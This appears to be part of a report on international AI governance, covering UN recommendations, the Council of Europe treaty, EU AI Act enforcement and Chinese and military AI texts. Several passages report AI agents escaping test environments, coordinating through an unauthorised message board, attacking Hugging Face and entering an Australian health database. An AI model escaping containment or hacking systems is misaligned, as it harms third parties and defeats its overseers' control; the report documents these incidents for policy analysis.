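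The implementation gap reflects a lack of both follow-up and money. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI estimated that AI capacity building would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. One existing UN development fund had opened a programme for digital projects in 2023 and financed only one, for $250,000.

### The seven recommendations

The members' first recommendation was an international scientific panel, to give all governments the same account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Its 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly survey, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. They would mainly collect and assess other people's research.

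The second was a policy dialogue in which governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year, once mainly about opportunities and once mainly about risks. It was meant to make national rules more compatible. Governments could also use it to voluntarily report incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The members suggested risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an early topic, which would have extended the ministers' discussion of shared thresholds at Seoul to a much larger group of countries.

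The third was a standards exchange, to deal with the confusion over definitions. Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a common register of terms and of ways to measure AI systems, evaluate existing standards and identify missing ones. For example, a government buying a medical chatbot described as "safe" could look up which tests support that claim.

The fourth and fifth proposals would help countries that lack resources. A capacity development network would link training centres, one or two in each region, and give researchers access to computing power and data. A global fund would pay for some of this, along with testing tools and data sets. The members thought a modest sum could support small models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language, but they did not promise poorer countries the computing power for frontier AI, which even rich governments struggle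 to get.

The sixth was a global framework for training data. It would provide common definitions, standards on where data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The members wanted to keep a few companies from controlling the most useful data, and to help groups share records without giving up their rights to them.

The seventh was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. It would provide staff for the panel and the dialogue, help with the other projects, and keep the UN's agencies from contradicting one another.

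The seven recommendations would mostly help governments understand AI, discuss it and get access to it. That is a reasonable programme for the 118 countries in the advisory body's count, few of which have frontier developers to regulate. It does much less about the severe risks that the Bletchley governments had described, and none of the recommendations would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

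### Why the members did not propose an agency

The advisory body's terms of reference included considering a new international agency. During the consultations, some people asked for an institution with "muscle and teeth". The members decided against a new agency for the time being. They concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. States would also need to accept treaty obligations before an agency could enforce any. The members therefore limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

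The members also doubted that the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. The agency offers countries help with peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons. This arrangement depends on materials that are scarce and mostly under state control. In the members' view, AI has no such materials, and private companies hold much of the most powerful technology. The members were more hopeful about bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty.

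The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI would reconsider if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". It suggested three possible triggers:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not think existed in 2024

An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

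These triggers are too vague to be of much use. Some researchers would have said in 2024 that there was already a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI, and others would deny it today. The members did not propose a test for any of the triggers or name anyone to decide whether one had occurred. They left that decision to member states, whose reluctance to create an agency was a reason for not proposing one.

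The members recognised part of the problem. They warned that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if governments wait for a threat to appear, and they wanted the scientific panel to monitor for threats. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the panel published a brief in September 2026 on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The incident is at least a warning about containment, and the case for monitoring is probably stronger than it was in 2024.

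### What entered the Global Digital Compact

Leaders adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider UN agreement. It covers internet access, online safety and data as well as AI. OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, says the advisory body's seven recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. This claim calls for some caution because the final report came out in the same month as the Compact, which diplomats had been negotiating for much of the year. The diplomats knew the advisory body's ideas mainly from an interim report and from briefings.

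| Recommendation | What leaders agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To create one, with details to follow |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | To start a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, without a fixed frequency |
| Standards exchange | To call on standards bodies to cooperate |
| Capacity development network | To support partnerships and use existing UN programmes |
| Global fund | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
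| Training data framework | To set up a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | To ask for a proposal for an office covering all digital technology, built on an existing one |

The Compact kept the proposals for a panel and a dialogue most nearly intact, probably because they cost little and do not commit any government to a policy. But it gave the dialogue no role in sharing serious incidents, which was the part of the original proposal most useful for safety. The proposal for a fund changed the most, from the advisory body's recommendation to create one to a request from leaders for a paper on how voluntary contributions might pay for something similar.

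The UN turned the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which works on the whole Compact rather than on AI alone. The UN therefore did not get the dedicated AI team that the members thought the other six proposals needed. This may not be a bad outcome, because a new AI office would also have had to coordinate with the people who handle data and internet policy.

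### The scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue

Governments took eleven months to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work, and set out the terms in a resolution of August 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count this resolution among the UN's main steps towards a global framework. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Bengio's report is under a similar restriction. The resolution again limits the work to non-military AI.

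The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva the same month. The Atlantic Council wrote that the session's familiar debates about cooperation and standards mattered less than a quieter discussion of practical questions, such as who will test systems, share information and coordinate responses. Participants also recognised that excluding much of the world from these decisions had become a serious problem.

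The commentary adds that organisations report AI incidents inconsistently, if at all, and that without common categories it is nearly impossible to compare risks between countries. The advisory body had wanted governments to share information about serious incidents through this kind of meeting. The Atlantic Council proposes starting with technical cooperation, including shared reporting standards and regional networks of institutes, without waiting for a political agreement. This is sensible for standards and training but less convincing for incidents at frontier companies, because a government may treat the details as a security secret.

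### The Security Council and the Bridgetown summit

AI had become a major subject at the UN by the autumn of 2026. In the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

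Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports proposals from invited experts and executives. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

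These requests go well beyond the two 2024 resolutions. The executives may have been sincere, but they risk little by asking the UN for rules while the US government opposes them. Developers would have the most to lose from Delangue's proposal, because the records could show outsiders exactly how a company's safeguards failed. His company had been the victim, and it also has a commercial interest in openness.

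Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight. He wanted credible evaluations of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he considered international oversight necessary for humanity to keep control of AI.

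According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres said in his speech that he wanted countries to strengthen their own approaches while using common terms and comparable assessments, rather than adopt uniform rules. The AI safety institutes' pilot tests suggest that comparable assessments alone could take up most of the year, since three experienced teams got different scores from the same model. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for this effort.

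The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), according to Xinhua. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but Xinhua gives no details of how it would work.

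At the summit, Guterres said that a UN-supported network for capacity building now had 27 centres in five regions. The advisory body's fourth recommendation had so been carried out, although the Compact had not named such a network. The body had also recommended a fund, but more than two years later, WAM reports, Guterres was still proposing to establish one.

### Legitimacy, speed and American opposition

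The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI conceded that the UN is "far from perfect" but claimed that its inclusiveness gives it a legitimacy that no other forum has. The argument is partly about fairness. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, but a country outside every such group could suffer the same intrusion and have no established partner to ask for help.

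The advisory body also argued that including more countries makes rules more effective, because if only some countries forbid a dangerous kind of AI, developers can move to one that allows it. This argument is sound in the long run, but frontier development currently depends on a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments would restrain more developers than one among the 118 countries in the advisory body's count. Drafters seeking universal agreement also tend to remove whatever any important government dislikes, which may be why the first resolution doesn't mention loss of control.

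The UN's record on speed is mixed. Bengio's interim report took six months, while 22 months passed between the Compact and the UN panel's preliminary report. But governments spent half of that time negotiating the panel's terms, before any scientist could start work. Once the panel existed, it took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that the UN can be reasonably quick when experts don't need governments to approve each step, but a risk framework does need that approval.

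Limited expertise is a more lasting weakness. The panel can assess published research and, with Bengio as co-chair, is unlikely to misunderstand it. But the UN has no team like the British institute's to test unreleased models. It would need to rely on the national institutes, which depend on companies and, as Britain learned in September 2026, on permission from Washington. Guterres's independent oversight would therefore first require an agreement on access.

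The United States has also changed its position. In March 2024 its representative said that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. By September 2026 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on all member states, and the United States can veto its decisions.

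The UN can run the panel, the Dialogue and the training centres despite American opposition, and these proposals mattered most to countries with few AI resources. It cannot inspect American models or compel American companies to report incidents. A voluntary incident register would be the most promising first step, because Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for some form of reporting or notification system. But the White House could ask American companies to withhold incident reports, as it briefly asked them to withhold new models.

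## The Council of Europe treaty and the EU AI Act

The UN cannot compel a developer to do anything, and almost none of the other agreements up to the end of 2024 are legally binding. The two exceptions, both from 2024, are the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty between states, and the EU's AI Act, which is a law that applies directly to companies. By late 2026 the treaty had not yet come into force, while the European Commission had begun using the Act to question frontier developers.

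### What a framework convention is

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on general principles and a way to keep meeting, and leave most of the details to later agreements or national law. The UN's 1992 climate convention worked this way, and binding emissions targets followed five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. The preamble to the AI convention similarly allows for "further instruments" on specific issues.

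The Council of Europe began work on the treaty in 2019 with a committee that studied its feasibility. A second committee began drafting the text in 2022. The Council's 46 member states negotiated with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, while 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. China was not involved. The treaty's members could invite China to join only after the treaty enters into force and if they all agree.

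### Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law

The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, wherever the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It aims to make states apply their existing obligations to AI and creates no new human rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). For example, a country that already forbids discrimination in hiring must make sure the ban still works when software ranks the applicants.

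To protect democracy and the rule of law, states must take measures against the use of AI to undermine institutions such as independent courts. They must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form their own opinions. Other articles cover dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability, mostly in a sentence or two each.

The article on remedies is more concrete. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected should get enough information to contest its decisions and be able to complain to an authority. However, each state decides what counts as a significant effect.

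The convention doesn't mention loss of control. The explanatory report comes closest, with a comment that human oversight should, where appropriate, include "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The report is only guidance on how to read the treaty, so a state that ignored this comment would not necessarily break the treaty.

### The article on risk and impact management

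Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should reflect how severe and probable the harm is and continue throughout a system's life. They should include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes.

Suppose a tax authority wants software to choose whom to audit. Under rules that follow Article 16, the authority would consider who might be wrongly singled out and perhaps ask some of those people for their views. It would then test the software, record the risks, and repeat the assessment when the supplier changes the model. The Council of Europe says testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

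A government could apply the same article to frontier AI, since a biological attack would violate people's right to life. But the treaty sets no risk thresholds and names no dangerous capabilities, so little in it would prevent a government from ignoring frontier AI.

Article 16 also requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state then decides whether to impose one and is not obliged to do so.

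### Private companies, national security and research

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including the developers of frontier AI, each state must either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

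Three parties have so far declared how they will address private companies, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures but has not specified them.

The Council of Europe says these measures can be voluntary, so a government might try to meet a binding obligation by pointing to promises like those companies made at Seoul.

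States also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. If a model has both civilian and security uses, the treaty still covers the civilian ones.

The exemption for research may matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A state could argue that the convention covers such tests, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers may violate their privacy. But this would be harder to argue before an attack, when supervision could still prevent it.

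### Signatures, ratifications and the conference of the parties

In late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl. Fifteen were member states of the Council of Europe, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others were the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news report *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* (SUD.UA). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

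The treaty enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so unless some do, the three will have to come from the other 15 European signatories. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until April 2027. Until it is in force, its obligations do not bind anyone, including the EU.

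Once the treaty is in force, representatives of its members will meet as the Conference of the Parties. They will discuss how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments, and help settle disputes. Each member must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The conference can make recommendations, but these will not be legally binding.

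Compliance therefore depends mainly on national bodies. Each state must give at least one of them the independence, powers and expertise to oversee the treaty, but it can use an existing regulator or a unit within a ministry.

### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models or systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based, so it matters more for international safety than most domestic laws. A developer in California or Beijing must comply or stay out of the EU market.

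The AI Act's most important rules for frontier AI cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm. A developer must presume that its model belongs to this class if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

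Legislators chose computing power because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because regulators can measure it before anyone tests the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the EU's threshold with others. President Biden's executive order required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a California bill that the governor vetoed used the same threshold as the order. Proposals for an international treaty generally set a lower threshold than the EU's.

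### Estimating whether a model crosses the line

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute (C) from its number of parameters (N), the adjustable values that training sets, and the number of tokens (D), the short pieces of text it learned from:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

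The largest version of Llama 3.1, the Meta model that the AI safety institutes used in their pilot test, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about the same amount of text, used roughly 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. A model trained on that much text would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

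The formula is only an approximation, and it leaves out later stages of development. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should also count the computing power used to improve a model after its main training or to run it when it answers questions. Computing power used for answering questions matters because some models perform much better with more time to reason.

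### What developers of these models must do

The AI Act places four main duties on the developers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks they must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had named many of these risks but left companies to respond voluntarily.

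The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the legal duties. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers write a safety framework, much as they do under the Seoul commitments, but they also submit it to a regulator that can ask questions about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

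### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

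The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

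A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. The Commission was still building secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report that relays reporting by the news site Heise.

According to the same report, the requests followed incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

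The only enforcement reported so far has been questions from the Commission. This is normal at the start of an investigation, and it goes further than an AI safety institute can, since an institute can only ask for cooperation. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large American companies under other digital laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under its digital markets rules. It has yet to show that it would take a popular AI model off the European market, which would anger both the model's users and the US government.

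### How the two texts compare

| | Council of Europe convention | AI Act's rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that ratify, and the EU | Companies that offer such models in the EU |
| What it covers | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | The most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What is required | National measures to assess and reduce risks, and remedies for those affected | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
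| Who enforces | National oversight bodies; the conference can only recommend | The European Commission |
| Penalties | None in the treaty | Fines, restrictions and recall |
| Status in late 2026 | Not in force | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The EU will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies already have to do in the EU. It could matter more in a country with no AI law, but such a country is free to choose weaker measures.

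Neither the treaty nor the AI Act yet offers much help to the rejected job applicant in Deepak P's example. The treaty is not in force, and the EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, which include hiring software, until 2 December 2027.

### Whether the drafters weakened the treaty too much

Critics of the convention argue that its drafters weakened it to win signatures, above all from the United States. Much in the text supports this view. States can choose how to treat private companies, need not apply the treaty to national security, and often have to act only "as appropriate". The choice over private companies is the most damaging for AI safety because such companies build frontier AI.

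The drafters reply that a framework is meant to be a starting point. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters expect states that do not apply the full obligations to companies to change their approach as their regulation develops. Members can also add protocols later, and Norway accepted the stronger option from the start. Starting with a framework is reasonable when the alternative is a strict treaty that only a few European countries would join.

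The drafters made concessions to get wide participation, but this has not worked very well so far. Two years later, the treaty does not have enough ratifications to enter into force. Of the 11 countries outside Europe's institutions that helped negotiate the text, only five have signed. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI makes ratification unlikely soon.

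### Whether the AI Act burdens innovation

Critics often complain that the AI Act will slow European companies down and lead foreign ones to keep their best models out of Europe. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Virkkunen's answer that the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest".

The complaint is weakest for the rules on systemic risk. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations can usually afford to test it, and the large developers had already promised at Seoul to do much of what these rules require. The complaint is stronger for smaller companies, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and, in most cases, keep technical documentation. The EU implicitly accepted part of the criticism when it postponed the rules on high-risk systems. But the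 postponement also undermines Virkkunen's point about certainty, because companies that prepared early now benefit less from having done so.

### Whether the law will age quickly

The compute threshold can become outdated by covering too many models or too few. Bengio's interim report found that developers were using about four times more computing power each year for their leading models. At that rate, a developer that trains with a tenth of the threshold today will cross it in about 20 months, so the threshold will come to cover models no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and then fall below the threshold.

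Virkkunen calls the Act "durable", and the EU partly planned for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law. But raising the threshold would exempt more small models that have become dangerous, and lowering it would cover more harmless ones, so no single number solves both problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that some experts want to revise such thresholds every couple of months. That would keep them current but make it hard for developers to know which rules will apply to a model they are still training.

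The Commission's power to add individual models is probably the better way to deal with small but dangerous ones. To use it, the Commission has to learn that such a model exists. Verdict reports that the Commission now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

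## Chinese proposals, US–China talks and declarations on military AI

China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty. Since 2023 it has made its own proposals and held occasional talks on AI with the United States. Its proposals give the UN and developing countries a larger role. The treaty and the AI Act do not cover military AI, which governments have addressed in separate declarations.

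### The Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). This was one day after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Five days after the announcement, China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

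The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles. On sovereignty, it asks those who supply AI to other countries to obey local laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Western governments also worry about foreign interference in elections, but this wording is broad enough that Beijing could apply it to a foreign chatbot that discusses Chinese politics freely.

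China also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip restrictions.

The safety proposals are more general. China wants a testing system based on risk levels, and wants developers to keep AI under human control and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It does not suggest who would do the testing or which results should stop a release. It supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, a fairly small commitment. A year later, the UN's advisory body considered a new agency and decided against one for now.

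China wants countries to fight misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, but it also wants AI technologies to be publicly available under open-source terms. These two principles are hard to reconcile because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it. The Initiative doesn't discuss whether some models are too dangerous to share in this way.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

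In September 2024 TC260, a Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a longer text to put the Initiative into practice. According to Zhang's *China*, a lawyer's overview of the text, the Framework is neither a law nor a national standard. It may still matter inside China. In *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, expected new Chinese standards largely to follow the Framework's basic elements.

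The committee sorted 26 risks into two groups of 13. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computer systems, and application risks come from how people use AI. It paired each risk with technical measures and broader governance measures. The table gives one example from each subgroup.

| Source of risk | Example | Technical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Attackers design inputs that mislead a model | Secure development standards at every stage |
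| Data | Harmful or false material gets into the training data | Accurate and diverse sources, without sensitive data on weapons |
| AI systems | Foreign export restrictions cut off chips and software | Attention to the security of suppliers, and quick repair of flaws |
| Cyberspace | People use AI to automate cyberattacks | Protection of the model against tampering |
| Real world | AI helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Limits on what a service does, and tracing of what people use it for |
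| Cognition | People spread fake news and shape opinion with bots | Tools to detect AI-generated content |
| Ethics | AI becomes uncontrollable | Emergency controls for systems in key sectors |

Some of these pairs make sense. Keeping data on biological weapons out of the training set is a good precaution because a jailbreak cannot easily extract what a model never learned. The measure against cyberattacks, protecting the model from tampering, is much weaker because it keeps the model's answers reliable but does not stop a hacker from using them in an attack.

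The governance measures are even less precise, because the committee gave the same list for all 13 application risks. The most interesting item is a register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. The threshold resembles the EU's for models with systemic risk, but the committee didn't give a number. It also wanted developers and service providers to share information about incidents, and called for emergency plans and drills.

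### Loss of control in the Chinese framework

The committee describes loss of control in unusually vivid terms for an official document, warning that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), an outside reading of the framework, also highlighted this passage.

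However, the committee listed this risk last, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, fertility and education. It paired the risk with only one technical measure, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. Such controls would help if a deployed system misbehaved in a power station. They would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because those agents were still in testing.

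Elsewhere the committee advised developers to test models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and to write detailed reports on any safety problems. This advice is closer to what a frontier developer needs, but it covers every kind of AI product and doesn't require extra care with a model that has shown signs of copying itself or deceiving its testers.

### Agreement and disagreement with Bletchley

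China's texts share much with the Bletchley Declaration. The Chinese framework and the declaration both identify biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers, support policies based on the level of risk, and discuss countries with few AI resources.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Chinese framework differ most on which systems need special attention. The Bletchley governments singled out frontier AI and gave its developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The Chinese committee wrote about AI in general and spread responsibility among developers, service providers and users. It advises ordinary users, for example, to read the terms of service. This makes the framework more useful to a hospital or a bank, but less useful to a regulator deciding what to ask the developer of a new frontier model.

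The Chinese texts also count threats to the state as safety risks. The framework covers "ideological security", interference in other countries' affairs and challenges to the traditional social order, none of which the Bletchley governments named as risks. It treats other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk, but says Chinese developers who supply models abroad should comply with export controls. The committee therefore seems to object to export controls only when they are imposed on China.

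### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and also raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, objected to American restrictions on China's technology and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

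American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over US technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

The most likely reason the talks were not soon repeated is that each side wanted to discuss something the other didn't. China had little reason to describe its models' weaknesses to a government that was trying to slow their development, and the United States would not give China access to chips in exchange for talks about safety. The US election six months later made an early second round even less likely, since China might have been making concessions to an administration about to leave office.

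### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept, because neither country was proposing to give that decision to a machine, and it contained no means of verification.

The agreement was also narrow, covering the decision itself but not the information on which a leader bases it. An AI system that analyses satellite data could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond could believe it. A human would still make the decision, so both countries would have complied with the agreement.

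Still, two rival nuclear powers had agreed on a sentence about AI and weapons, which the Geneva talks had not achieved. They probably agreed because it did not require either side to give up a technology it wanted.

### The declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Participating governments issued a general call for responsible use. At the summit, the United States launched a more specific document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

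South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, where governments endorsed a Blueprint for Action. None of the three texts is legally binding.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia, which had no invitation |
| Political Declaration, February 2023, revised that November | The United States and more than 50 others by the end of 2024 | China and Russia |
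| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |

China joined the most general of these texts but not the two more detailed ones. The Blueprint calls for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons, so it would cover the faulty satellite analysis. Two months after declining to endorse it, China agreed to the narrower sentence in Lima. The nuclear wording may not have been China's only or main objection to the Blueprint.

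The American record is not entirely consistent either. The first version of the Political Declaration included a similar clause on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it in the November revision, before more countries joined.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. It gave countries outside the two summits a chance to submit their views but did not restrict any weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

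### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go much further than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

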